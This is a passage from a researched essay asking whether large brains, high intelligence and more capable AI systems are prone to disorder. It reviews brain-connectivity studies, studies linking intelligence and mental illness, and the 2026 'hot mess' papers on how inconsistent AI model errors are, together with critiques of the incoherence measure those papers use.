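The prediction about human wiring has held up fairly well. Diffusion scans show the relative strength of connections but don't count fibres. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, converted these strengths into fibre counts. They based the conversion on the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves, because microscopists had already counted its fibres per square millimetre. They applied it to scans of 1,065 people, with the cortex divided into 360 areas.

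By this estimate, two areas in the same half of the brain typically share about 6,200 fibres, and two areas in opposite halves share about 1,300. An average area contains about 32 million of the neurons that send out such fibres, but fewer than 11 per cent of them connect to anything beyond the neighbouring area. Another way of processing the scans gave lower counts, about 1,100 fibres within the same half and 130 between halves. Rosen and Halgren think their figures are probably right to within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough to show that long connections are sparse.

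A sparse connection may still be good enough. In *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex*, a commentary on the mouse and macaque study, Finlay (2016) warns against expecting connectivity to solve every problem it causes. Larger brains partly make up for the longer distances with thicker and better insulated fibres.

*Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020), a comparison of 123 mammals, is harder to reconcile with the idea that large brains are badly connected. Yaniv Assaf of Tel Aviv University and his collaborators scanned the brains of dead animals, from tiny bats to bulls and dolphins, and of 32 living people. They counted the steps a message must take between parts of the network. Tel Aviv University's *MRI scan of the brains of 130 species of mammals, including humans* (2020) reports that this number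 was the same whatever the size of the brain, whereas it should rise with size if size alone disconnected a brain.

But counting steps leaves out the strength of each connection, so a link of a hundred fibres counts the same as a link of a million. Assaf's team also divided every brain into 200 regions, so a region in a large brain can be thousands of times bigger than one in a bat's, and the step count doesn't measure any loss of wiring inside it.

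Later analyses of the same collection of scans disagree about how much brain size matters. *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals* (Suarez, Yovel and colleagues, 2022) found similar proportions of short, medium and long connections across the main groups of mammals, whereas the comparison of 14 primates found a smaller share of long connections in larger brains. The 2022 paper cautions that dividing all brains into the same number of regions may hide important differences. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) found that distance interferes more with communication in larger brains. In its models, small brains were better at sending a signal along the single best route, and large brains at spreading it along many routes at once.

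These results are compatible if large brains keep roughly the same number of steps but rely on weaker long links. That would support Horvát's claim about wiring. Horvát's further claim, that weaker links cause illness, needs different evidence. Every human brain has sparse long connections, but fewer than one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia, so something else must distinguish those who fall ill.

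Some evidence suggests that particular long connections in the brain are involved in mental illness. Scientific American's *How Human Brains Are Different* reports that Martijn van den Heuvel, James Rilling and their colleagues found 33 connections that people have and chimpanzees lack. These were longer than the 255 connections the two species share, and more important to the efficiency of the network. In a later study, the same researchers found that schizophrenia disrupts the human-specific connections more than the shared ones. Rilling said this "raises the possibility" that the new connections had a drawback.

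Such a risk of mental illness would come from new wiring rather than from size. For example, the connection between the two main language areas is stronger in people than in chimpanzees, even though the human brain is about three times as large. Damage to long connections might also be a result of schizophrenia rather than its cause.

### Do elephants and whales suffer more?

Nobody appears to have measured how common mental disorders are in elephants or whales, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Doctors diagnose schizophrenia, for example, largely from what patients say about voices and beliefs, and elephants and whales can't give such reports.

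The existing evidence is scattered and has little to do with brain size. Bradshaw and colleagues (2005), in *Elephant breakdown*, compared post-traumatic stress disorder in people with the behaviour of African elephants that had lived through culls and lost their families. If the comparison is sound, violence caused the elephants' behaviour. Zoo elephants often sway or pace for long periods, but so do many smaller animals in cages.

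Pathologists can at least examine animals' brains for signs of Alzheimer disease. *Alzheimer's disease-like neuropathology in three species of oceanic dolphin* (Vacher and colleagues, 2022) describes the brains of 22 toothed whales and dolphins stranded in Scotland. Three old animals, including a pilot whale, had both of the protein deposits typical of the human disease, but the researchers could not tell whether the animals had suffered the same memory loss. Some old mouse lemurs, whose brains weigh about two grams, also develop one of these deposits, so it evidently does not require a large brain.

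### Did fast growth strain the energy supply?

A separate argument that large brains have drawbacks is based on their energy needs. In *Metabolic changes in schizophrenia and human brain evolution*, Khaitovich, Lockstone and colleagues (2008) proposed that the human brain grew so quickly that it now runs close to the limit of its energy supply. A small disturbance could then impair thinking, and schizophrenia would be a harmful by-product of human evolution.

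One study examined 22 biological processes in which gene activity in the brain seems to have changed under natural selection during recent human evolution. Using data from the brains of 105 people, it found that schizophrenia altered gene activity in six of the 22 processes, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. All six are related to energy.

The researchers then measured 21 small molecules, or groups of them, in tissue from the front of the brain. The samples came from 10 people with schizophrenia, 12 people without it, five chimpanzees and six macaques. Levels of nine of the molecules differed between the patients and the healthy people. Since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, the levels of these nine had changed 2.8 times as much in the human line as in the chimpanzee line. For the other 12, the ratio was 0.8. In eight of the nine, the illness had shifted the level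 in the opposite direction to human evolution.

Chance could produce part of this pattern, because the same 12 healthy people appear in both comparisons. If they happened to have unusually low levels of creatine, one of the nine molecules, it would look as if evolution had lowered creatine and schizophrenia had raised it. The team's genetic checks avoid this problem. Genes related to the nine molecules differ more between humans and chimpanzees than genes related to the other 12 molecules, and they show more signs of recent selection, though neither difference is overwhelming.

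All the patients had taken antipsychotic drugs, which may have changed their brain chemistry. Khaitovich and colleagues chose people who had received relatively little medication, but they could not rule out an effect. They also acknowledge that their study does not directly connect the chemical changes with thinking.

The study's data give even less support to a claim about brain size. The study did not compare larger human brains with smaller ones, and it could not determine whether selection had favoured better thinking or a better fuel supply for a brain that had already grown. The signs of selection it can detect go back only about 200,000 years, almost two million years after the increase in brain size. The magazine Maclean's nevertheless covered the study under the title *Why Our Brains are Too Big*.

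Later work on metabolism complicates this account. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports that the chemistry of human muscle has also evolved unusually fast, so rapid change is not unique to an expanding brain. *Immunometabolic reprogramming of central and peripheral immune cells in mental disorders*, a recent review, describes a complex disturbance in how cells use glucose in schizophrenia rather than a simple shortfall. Khaitovich and colleagues had themselves found that energy genes became more active about as often as they became less active.

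Geneticists have since looked for traces of human evolution in the DNA variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia. *Genetic Markers of Human Evolution Are Enriched in Schizophrenia* (Srinivasan et al., 2016) used the Neanderthal genome to find stretches of DNA that probably changed under selection after our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals. Risk variants were more common in those stretches than elsewhere. But Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so changes made after the split probably didn't enlarge the human brain.

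Pardiñas and colleagues (2018) offer a different explanation in *Common schizophrenia alleles are enriched in mutation-intolerant genes and in regions under strong background selection*. When natural selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the DNA around it. This reduces genetic variation there and makes it easier for other, mildly harmful variants to become common by chance. On this account, schizophrenia risk variants persist because selection has been too weak to remove them, and they need not provide any benefit.

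### People with larger and smaller brains

Human brains also differ in size, so the idea can be tested in people. A brain one standard deviation above the average has about 10 per cent more volume and is about 3 per cent longer. If human connections become rarer with distance as steeply as the macaque's do, relative to brain size, and fibres don't lengthen in larger brains, a connection at the average distance would be about 15 per cent less likely in the larger brain. If that raised the risk of schizophrenia, people with the illness should have slightly larger brains than other people.

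Haijma and colleagues (2013), in *Brain volumes in schizophrenia*, combined 317 studies and found that the brains of medicated patients with schizophrenia were on average 2.6 per cent smaller than those of healthy people, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Illness and drugs can both shrink the brain, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the patients' brains were smaller before they became ill. The space inside the skull, which was 2.0 per cent smaller, is a better guide because it reflects the brain's growth in childhood and doesn't shrink when the brain does.

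Large collaborations have since pooled scans from many hospitals to make the same comparison for other conditions, including bipolar disorder (Hibar and colleagues, 2016), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD (Hoogman and colleagues, 2017), and autism (van Rooij and colleagues, 2018). ADHD involves persistent inattention, restlessness or both, and autism involves difficulties with social communication and a strong preference for routine. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition has more space inside the skull than a randomly chosen person without it.

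| Condition | People with the condition | Difference in skull volume, in standard deviations | Chance of the larger volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 8,327 | 0.17 smaller | 45% |
| Bipolar disorder | 1,710 | No clear difference | About 50% |
| ADHD | 1,713 | 0.10 smaller | 47% |
| Autism | 1,571 | About 0.1 larger | 53% |

All these differences are tiny and can't be used to diagnose anyone. Only the difference for autism is in the direction we would expect from the headlines.

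In autism, the timing of growth matters more than adult size. Hazlett and colleagues (2017), in *Early brain development in infants at high risk for autism spectrum disorder*, repeatedly scanned babies with an autistic older sibling. In the 15 who were later diagnosed with autism, the surface of the cortex expanded unusually fast between six and twelve months, and the whole brain grew too fast in the following year. Sacco and colleagues (2015), in *Head circumference and brain size in autism spectrum disorder*, combined earlier studies and found that the excess in brain size is largest in early childhood and mostly gone by adulthood.

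The early excess also occurs mainly in a minority of autistic people. Sacco and colleagues counted brain overgrowth in 142 of 1,558 autistic people, or 9 per cent. About 2 per cent of the general population would meet the usual cutoff of two standard deviations above average. Very large brains are therefore more common in autistic people, but most don't have one. When the two occur together, one need not cause the other. Mutations in the PTEN gene, for instance, can lead to both a very large head and autism.

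Larger human brains are also proportioned differently from smaller ones, which may be why the expected harm doesn't appear. Scans of more than 3,000 people, described by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), suggest that a larger brain devotes a greater share of its cortex to the areas that bring information together. The researchers concluded only that a bigger brain needs a different organisation, not that it is better.

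Genetic studies provide a further check, because a person's DNA is fixed before illness or treatment can affect the brain. *Genetic influences on schizophrenia and subcortical brain volumes* (Franke et al., 2016) found no overlap between the common variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and those that influence the volume inside the skull. *Genetic Markers of ADHD-Related Variations in Intracranial Volume* (Klein et al., 2019) did find an overlap for ADHD, with a genetic correlation of −0.22, which means that variants associated with a larger head tend to go with a lower risk of the disorder.

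## Are very intelligent people more prone to mental illness?

Brain volume accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in people's intelligence test scores, so high intelligence could carry a risk of mental illness even though large brains don't seem to. The idea that genius and madness are linked dates back at least to ancient Greece, and for a long time most of the evidence came from biographies of troubled artists and scientists. Researchers have since compared test scores with diagnoses in hundreds of thousands of people. More intelligent people have the same or a lower risk of most disorders, though bipolar disorder may be an exception.

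### Why high ability might have a price

The theoretical case for a link starts from evolution. Geneticists have bred mice in which a single gene is more active, and these mice learn unusually fast. If such a small change improves memory, it should have spread through natural selection long ago, unless better memory has a drawback. One possible drawback, suggested in *High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues, 2018), is that the mice also formed more intense and longer-lasting memories of frightening events.

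Some abilities have a best level even within a single task. Suppose that working on one thing for *t* seconds brings a reward of 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*), which rises quickly at first and then flattens, and that switching to something else takes five seconds. The average reward per second is then

$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.6t}}{t + 5}$$

This is highest for someone who switches after about three seconds. Someone who concentrates for 20 seconds each time gets less than 40 per cent as much. Drugs that sharpen attention show a similar pattern. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved test performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. Amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse.

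Improving one ability can also damage another. High doses of caffeine often cause anxiety and unsteady hands. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man whose memory seemed to have no limit, but who found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. Once natural selection has balanced two abilities against each other, increasing one further does more harm than good.

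This is a good reason to expect side effects from drugs or genetic changes that push one ability beyond its usual range, but a weaker reason to expect illness in naturally clever people. The drawback of higher intelligence could be something other than poor mental health, and people may differ in intelligence mainly for reasons that don't involve a trade-off. If infections, injuries and harmful mutations lower some people's scores, a high score would be a sign of a well-functioning brain, and clever people should be healthier than average.

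### A survey of Mensa members

Karpinski and colleagues looked for higher rates of mental illness among members of American Mensa, a society for people who have at some time scored in the top 2 per cent on an approved intelligence test. Members listed their conditions and marked whether a professional had diagnosed each one or they only suspected it. The 3,715 people who completed the survey had an average age of 53.

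| Condition | National average | Mensa, diagnosed | Mensa, diagnosed or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 9.5% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| Bipolar disorder alone | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Anxiety disorders | 10.9% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| ADHD | 4.1% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Autism | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Environmental allergies | 10.6% | 33.2% | 45.9% |

To explain these results, Karpinski and colleagues proposed a "hyper brain/hyper body" theory. They suggest that highly intelligent people react more strongly to their surroundings and therefore worry and brood more, and that the constant stress disturbs the immune system, which would account for the allergies.

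The survey had no comparison group, however, and its respondents had selected themselves twice, first by joining Mensa and then by replying. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) notes that children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem with their behaviour. A club that recruits by test score will therefore attract clever people with problems more than clever people without them. Scientific American's *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent* adds that people absorbed in intellectual pursuits may spend less time on exercise and socialising, both of which are good for health.

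Only 20 to 25 per cent of the members who had agreed to take part in research replied. (Scientific American gives a return rate of nearly 75 per cent, which seems to be the share of people who finished the survey after starting it.) Members with a diagnosis may have been more eager to answer questions about diagnoses.

Selection of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose that very intelligent people have mood disorders at the national rate of 9.5 per cent, but that those who have one are three and a half times as likely as the others to join Mensa and answer the survey. The survey would then find a rate of about 27 per cent. Nobody has measured how strong the selection was, so the result may still be true, but the survey can't separate an effect of intelligence from an effect of who joined and replied.

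The national figures also count different things. The one for depression covers people who had an episode within a single year. Karpinski and colleagues asked about current conditions too, but a member diagnosed 20 years earlier could easily have reported still having the condition. The largest figure for a diagnosed condition, a 42-fold risk of Asperger's syndrome (an older name for one form of autism), is based on 41 members with the diagnosis where one was expected. For autism as a whole, the diagnosed rate was barely above the national average.

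Selection may also explain the popular belief that gifted children are more anxious than others. In a French survey of a Facebook group about giftedness, 96 per cent of the adults who replied held this belief. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier, 2023) reviewed 240 articles and found no support for it. In one study it describes, 584 children and adolescents with IQs of 130 or more had lower anxiety than 4,923 others. Reviews of depression mostly found no difference. But the review left out studies of gifted children who also had a condition such as ADHD or autism, so it can't show how common those conditions are among gifted children.

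Karpinski and colleagues argue, reasonably, that many of the studies linking high intelligence with good health include few people with IQs above 115, so a rise in illness among the most intelligent 2 per cent could go unnoticed. To test for such a rise, researchers need thousands of very intelligent people and a comparison group from the same population.

### Comparisons within one population

Williams and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, the British health study that also supplied the brain scans for the research on brain size and intelligence. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 people who scored within two standard deviations of it. Both groups answered the same questions, and the researchers combined the answers with medical diagnoses.

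The table gives odds ratios. The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio below 1 means that the condition was less common in the high-ability group than in the average group. If 10 per cent of the average group had a condition, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 7 per cent of the high-ability group had it.

| Condition | Odds ratio for the high-ability group |
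|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| General anxiety | 0.69 |
| Depression | No significant difference |
| Insomnia | No significant difference |
| Social anxiety | No significant difference, few cases |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | No significant difference, few cases |
| Eating disorders | No significant difference, few cases |
| Bipolar disorder | No significant difference, few cases |
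| Schizophrenia | No significant difference, few cases |

For conditions with few cases, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. It had too few people with autism or ADHD to test the Mensa results for those conditions. The findings on anxiety are much firmer, and they are the opposite of the Mensa survey's. The high-ability group also scored slightly lower on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, and reported less social isolation.

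Post-traumatic stress disorder, which causes lasting distress after a frightening event, may be less common among highly intelligent people simply because they experience fewer such events. Their odds of having suffered abuse in childhood were 38 per cent lower. The high-ability group did have more allergies, as in the Mensa result, but their odds were only 13 per cent higher.

UK Biobank also has a selection problem, because its volunteers are healthier and better off than the average Briton. About 6 per cent of them were in the high-ability group, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected in the whole population. Williams and colleagues reply that they measured both groups in the same way, so the comparison should still be fair. That holds if illness was equally likely to discourage people of high and average ability from volunteering, which nobody can check from the volunteers alone.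 The participants were also middle-aged or older when they took the tests, and an earlier illness could have lowered some of their scores.

Data from military conscription in Norway avoid most of these problems. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) covers 272,351 men born in the 1970s, about 96 per cent of those eligible. At about 18, the men took tests of reasoning, arithmetic and vocabulary, and the army placed their scores in nine bands, each 7.5 IQ points wide. The researchers then looked up every mental disorder that GPs or emergency-room doctors had recorded when the men were aged 36 to 40.

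In the lowest band, 30 per cent of the men had a diagnosis. The share fell steadily with each higher band, to 10 per cent in the top one. The men in the top band had the lowest rate of every common disorder, so there was no sign of the upturn that Karpinski and colleagues had suggested.

Nordmo and colleagues also compared 87,583 men who had a brother in the study. Brothers usually share a home, a neighbourhood and their parents' income, so these can't explain why the brother with the higher score is healthier. The brothers' figures in the table also adjust for education. Each figure is the odds ratio for moving up one band.

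| Diagnosis | All men | Between brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Any mental disorder | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Depression | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Anxiety disorder | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ADHD | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.78 | 0.91 (uncertain) |
| Personality disorder | 0.80 | 0.95 (uncertain) |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Fifteen IQ points span two bands, so a man who scored 15 points higher than his brother had about 19 per cent lower odds of having any diagnosis. The relationship is weaker than among unrelated men, so family background and education probably explain some, but not all, of the overall pattern.

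Comparing brothers can't show that intelligence itself protects people. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and one of them may have had an illness or injury that affected both his score and his later health. Mental health problems in adolescence might also have lowered some of the test scores. Nordmo and colleagues suggest that low ability could lead to illness through, for example, the stress of failing at school, badly paid work and poorer treatment. If these explain the pattern, society could change it. Among men with low scores who left school after the compulsory years, 37.8 per cent had a diagnosis, compared with 8.5 per cent of men with high scores and a master's degree.

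Some of the gap may reflect who goes to the doctor. A man who never seeks help counts as healthy in these records, and intelligent men might be more inclined to manage alone. But this would explain the whole gap only if ill men in the bottom band were three times as likely to be diagnosed as ill men in the top band. That difference seems large for a country where care is available to all and nearly everyone sees a general practitioner at some point.

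### The exception of bipolar disorder

Bipolar disorder had the weakest relationship with ability in the Norwegian data, but some Swedish research suggests that the risk rises at the highest levels of ability. James MacCabe and his collaborators linked the school grades of Swedish 16-year-olds to later hospital records. Mind Hacks' *The ups and downs of smouldering talent* (2010) reports that the study covered almost three quarters of a million pupils, and that those with the highest grades were four times as likely as average pupils to be hospitalised with bipolar disorder. Global Family Doctor's *Exceptional intellectual ability associated with bipolar disorder* cautions that the link appeared only in males and that grades in subjects such as art, drama and music depend heavily on the assessor. Energy and confidence also raise grades, and people prone to mania may have plenty of both.

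Gale, Batty and colleagues (2013), in *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?*, used intelligence tests instead of grades and found a much smaller effect. They followed 1,049,607 Swedish conscripts for an average of nearly 23 years, during which 3,174 entered hospital with bipolar disorder. Overall, the risk fell as intelligence rose. As the researchers had predicted, the extra risk among the most intelligent involved "pure" bipolar disorder, without other mental disorders. By their strictest definition, which covered 817 men, the risk was 24 per cent above average in the top intelligence band and 56 per cent above average in the bottom one. Men with high verbal ability had a 60 per cent higher risk than men with average verbal ability.

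Even if these increases are real, they are small in absolute terms. About eight men in 10,000 were admitted to hospital with the strictly defined form, so a rise of 24 per cent would add about two more per 10,000.

The definition of "pure" could also create such a pattern by itself. Imagine two groups of 100,000 men, each with 300 cases of bipolar disorder. In the less intelligent group, 80 per cent of the patients also have another disorder, which leaves 60 pure cases. In the more intelligent group, only 60 per cent do, which leaves 120. Pure bipolar disorder would then be twice as common among the more intelligent men, even though bipolar disorder was equally common in both groups. In Sweden, highly intelligent men with bipolar disorder were in fact less likely to have another disorder, so this could explain some or all of the increase.

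A study of milder symptoms gives some further support for a link. *Childhood IQ and risk of bipolar disorder in adulthood* (Smith, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) compared the IQs of 1,881 British children at age eight with their answers at 22 or 23 to a questionnaire about periods of unusually high mood, energy and activity. The correlation was 0.159, so IQ accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in these symptoms. The average symptom score rose with IQ up to about 120, but children with IQs of 130 or more scored no higher than those between 120 and 129. The questionnaire does not diagnose bipolar disorder, and bright, sociable people may report bursts of energy without being ill.

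Reviews disagree about whether people with high IQs are more likely to develop bipolar disorder. *Impact of cognitive reserve on bipolar disorder* concludes that they are, while *Intellectual Functioning in Offspring of Parents with Bipolar Disorder* calls the relationship unclear. An earlier study of about 50,000 Swedish conscripts, which Smith and colleagues also cite, found no link. At most, the evidence supports a slightly higher risk of one uncommon form of the disorder, perhaps mainly in people with strong verbal skills.

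### Intelligence or education?

Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so a risk that seems to come from intelligence may come from schooling or from the traits that help people succeed at it. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to separate the effects of intelligence and education with a method called Mendelian randomisation. Parents pass on their gene variants roughly at random, and an illness in later life can't change them. If intelligence affects the risk of a disorder, people who inherit variants that favour intelligence should develop that disorder more or less often than other people. Yuan and colleagues used 178 variants linked to intelligence and 663 linked to education.

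At first, the variants for intelligence showed links with several disorders, including schizophrenia, obsessive–compulsive disorder and anorexia. After the researchers adjusted for education, only the link with schizophrenia remained. Higher intelligence went with a lower risk of schizophrenia.

This fits the Norwegian results and other research on schizophrenia. In *A quantitative meta-analysis of population-based studies of premorbid intelligence and schizophrenia*, Khandaker, Barnett and colleagues (2011) describe low intelligence before the illness as a sign that schizophrenia has roots in the brain's development. If so, the same early disturbance might lower intelligence test scores and later cause the illness.

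The results for education are more mixed. With intelligence held constant, genetic variants that favour longer schooling were linked to less depression and fewer suicide attempts, but also to more bipolar disorder, anxiety, anorexia and obsessive–compulsive disorder. This may help explain why bipolar disorder had a stronger link with Swedish school grades than with intelligence tests. However, some of the variants probably also influence personality, and could affect the risk of illness that way rather than through schooling. Yuan and colleagues found little statistical evidence of this, but they can't rule it out.

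The method also estimates only an average effect across the whole range of intelligence. If the risk fell at first and then rose among the most intelligent, this analysis would not detect the rise.

### Above the 96th percentile

The top band in Norway started at the 96th percentile, an IQ of about 126. It should contain about 11,000 men, only about 370 of them with IQs above 145. Nordmo and colleagues knew only which band each man was in, so they couldn't examine those 370 separately. If extreme intelligence had doubled their risk from 10 to 20 per cent, the rate for the whole band would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point. The data are therefore strong evidence against a general rise in illness among very intelligent men, but they can't rule out a rise among the few hundred with the highest IQs.

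They also cover only men, and only five years of their lives, in a country with generous welfare and health care. UK Biobank included women, and its participants were asked about disorders at any age. Williams and colleagues found that the differences between their high-ability and average groups did not depend on sex.

This evidence covers only minds within the human range. An IQ is a person's rank among other people, so the Norwegian trend can't be extended to a mind more intelligent than any human's. Studies of naturally intelligent people are also weak evidence about the effects of deliberately enhancing a brain, since whatever made these people intelligent may have improved many parts of the brain together. The fast-learning mice are closer to that case, because researchers altered one gene and made no other changes to help the brain adapt. Karpinski and colleagues suggest studying the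 mental and immune health of these mice in depth, which would test the supposed harms of enhancement more directly than another survey of intelligent people.

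## Do more capable AI systems behave in more disordered ways?

Just as large brains may be prone to mental illness, AI systems might behave in more disordered ways as they become more capable. This idea is easier to test than claims about brains, because developers release models in several sizes and anyone can ask a model the same question many times. The answer depends on what counts as disorder. A model may contradict itself from one attempt to the next or write as if it were in despair, but neither is the same as having a mental disorder.

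### A survey about intelligence and coherence

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was questioning a common fear that a superintelligent machine would pursue one badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, with total consistency. He observed that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage their own plans and keep changing their goals.

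To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, or how well each entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. Nobody ranked both, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent on average tended to be ranked as less coherent.

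This survey collected opinions from a small group with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. He also points out that behaviour can look incoherent because the observer can't follow the plan behind it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand less of what it does.

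An AI system can become less coherent and still have more effect on the world. Sohl-Dickstein suggests estimating this effect by multiplying an agent's capability by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rose tenfold while that fraction halved, the agent would still achieve five times as much. In a forum discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter objects that his reassurance about AI seems to hold only if stronger agents can never harm weaker ones.

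### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to look for the same pattern in the mistakes of AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a part that is the same on every attempt and a part that varies:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's average squared error that comes from inconsistency between its attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 on one attempt and 14 on the next. Its average answer, 13, is too high by 3, so the consistent part of the error (the squared bias) is 9. Each attempt is 1 away from that average, so the inconsistent part (the variance) is 1. The total error is 10, the average of the squared misses, 4 and 16, so the error-incoherence is 0.1. A model that answered 7 and then 13 would have an error of 9, all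 of it inconsistent, so its error-incoherence would be 1.

Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged in this sense, so Hägele and colleagues use a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. Broadly, a model's errors are consistent if it keeps choosing the same wrong option and inconsistent if it switches between options.

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while the amount of inconsistent error falls. The figures in this table are invented.

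| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 40% | 10% |
| Inconsistent share | 25% | 50% |
| Inconsistent error | 10% | 5% |
| Consistent error | 30% | 5% |

The stronger model has half as much inconsistent error as the weaker one, but twice the error-incoherence, which is the share of total error that is inconsistent. That share is higher only because the stronger model's consistent error is lower by even more, at a sixth of the weaker model's.

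Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, including some about being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at almost every question. For the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers put one of ten sets of sample questions before each question and ran three attempts with each set.

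### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding is that errors were more incoherent when the models wrote out longer reasoning before answering or took more actions to complete a task. This was true on every kind of task.

Models reason for longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual for that question, its errors were much more incoherent than in shorter attempts, although accuracy was about the same. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may also reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet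 4.

The results for size are weaker. Hägele and colleagues sorted the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. On the hardest questions, both kinds of error fell with size, but inconsistent error fell more slowly than consistent error, so its share of the total grew. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

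The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. The larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their consistent error shrank much faster than their inconsistent error. Hägele and colleagues think the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

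Combining several attempts reduces the inconsistency. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging ten answers cut the inconsistent error to about a tenth and did not change the consistent error. For the stronger model in the invented table, that would reduce the inconsistent error from 5 to 0.5 per cent and its share of the total from a half to about 9 per cent. The team tried this only with o4-mini on one test. Averaging is also impractical for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file.

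### Does the measure exaggerate the disorder?

A forum essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's definition of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary meaning, which is confused behaviour. Under that definition, a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing, and a model that almost never made a mistake could be highly incoherent if its few mistakes varied. The essay also notes that the errors of Gemma 3 models became more coherent as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions.

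Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied to the essay, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. In their own summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent".

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original team's code.

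| The model's nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1 |
| Four correct, five split between the two wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three for each option, as if picked at random | 0.94 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

When a model's most common answer to a question is correct, all its mistakes on that question count as inconsistent. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model that picks at random. As models improve, their most common answer is correct on more questions, so the score can rise even if they change their answers less often.

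Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. They used four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often an attempt differs from the model's usual answer. By all four measures, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest. The result was the same for the science questions. This is strong evidence that larger models in these families are less erratic, even on hard questions.

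This criticism weakens the finding about long reasoning less. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so the flaw in the measure should have lowered their error-incoherence on those questions, but it was higher.

Graham and colleagues also devised their own test, with 175 short questions to which no sensible agent should give contradictory answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to each of 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Each model kept to a single position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

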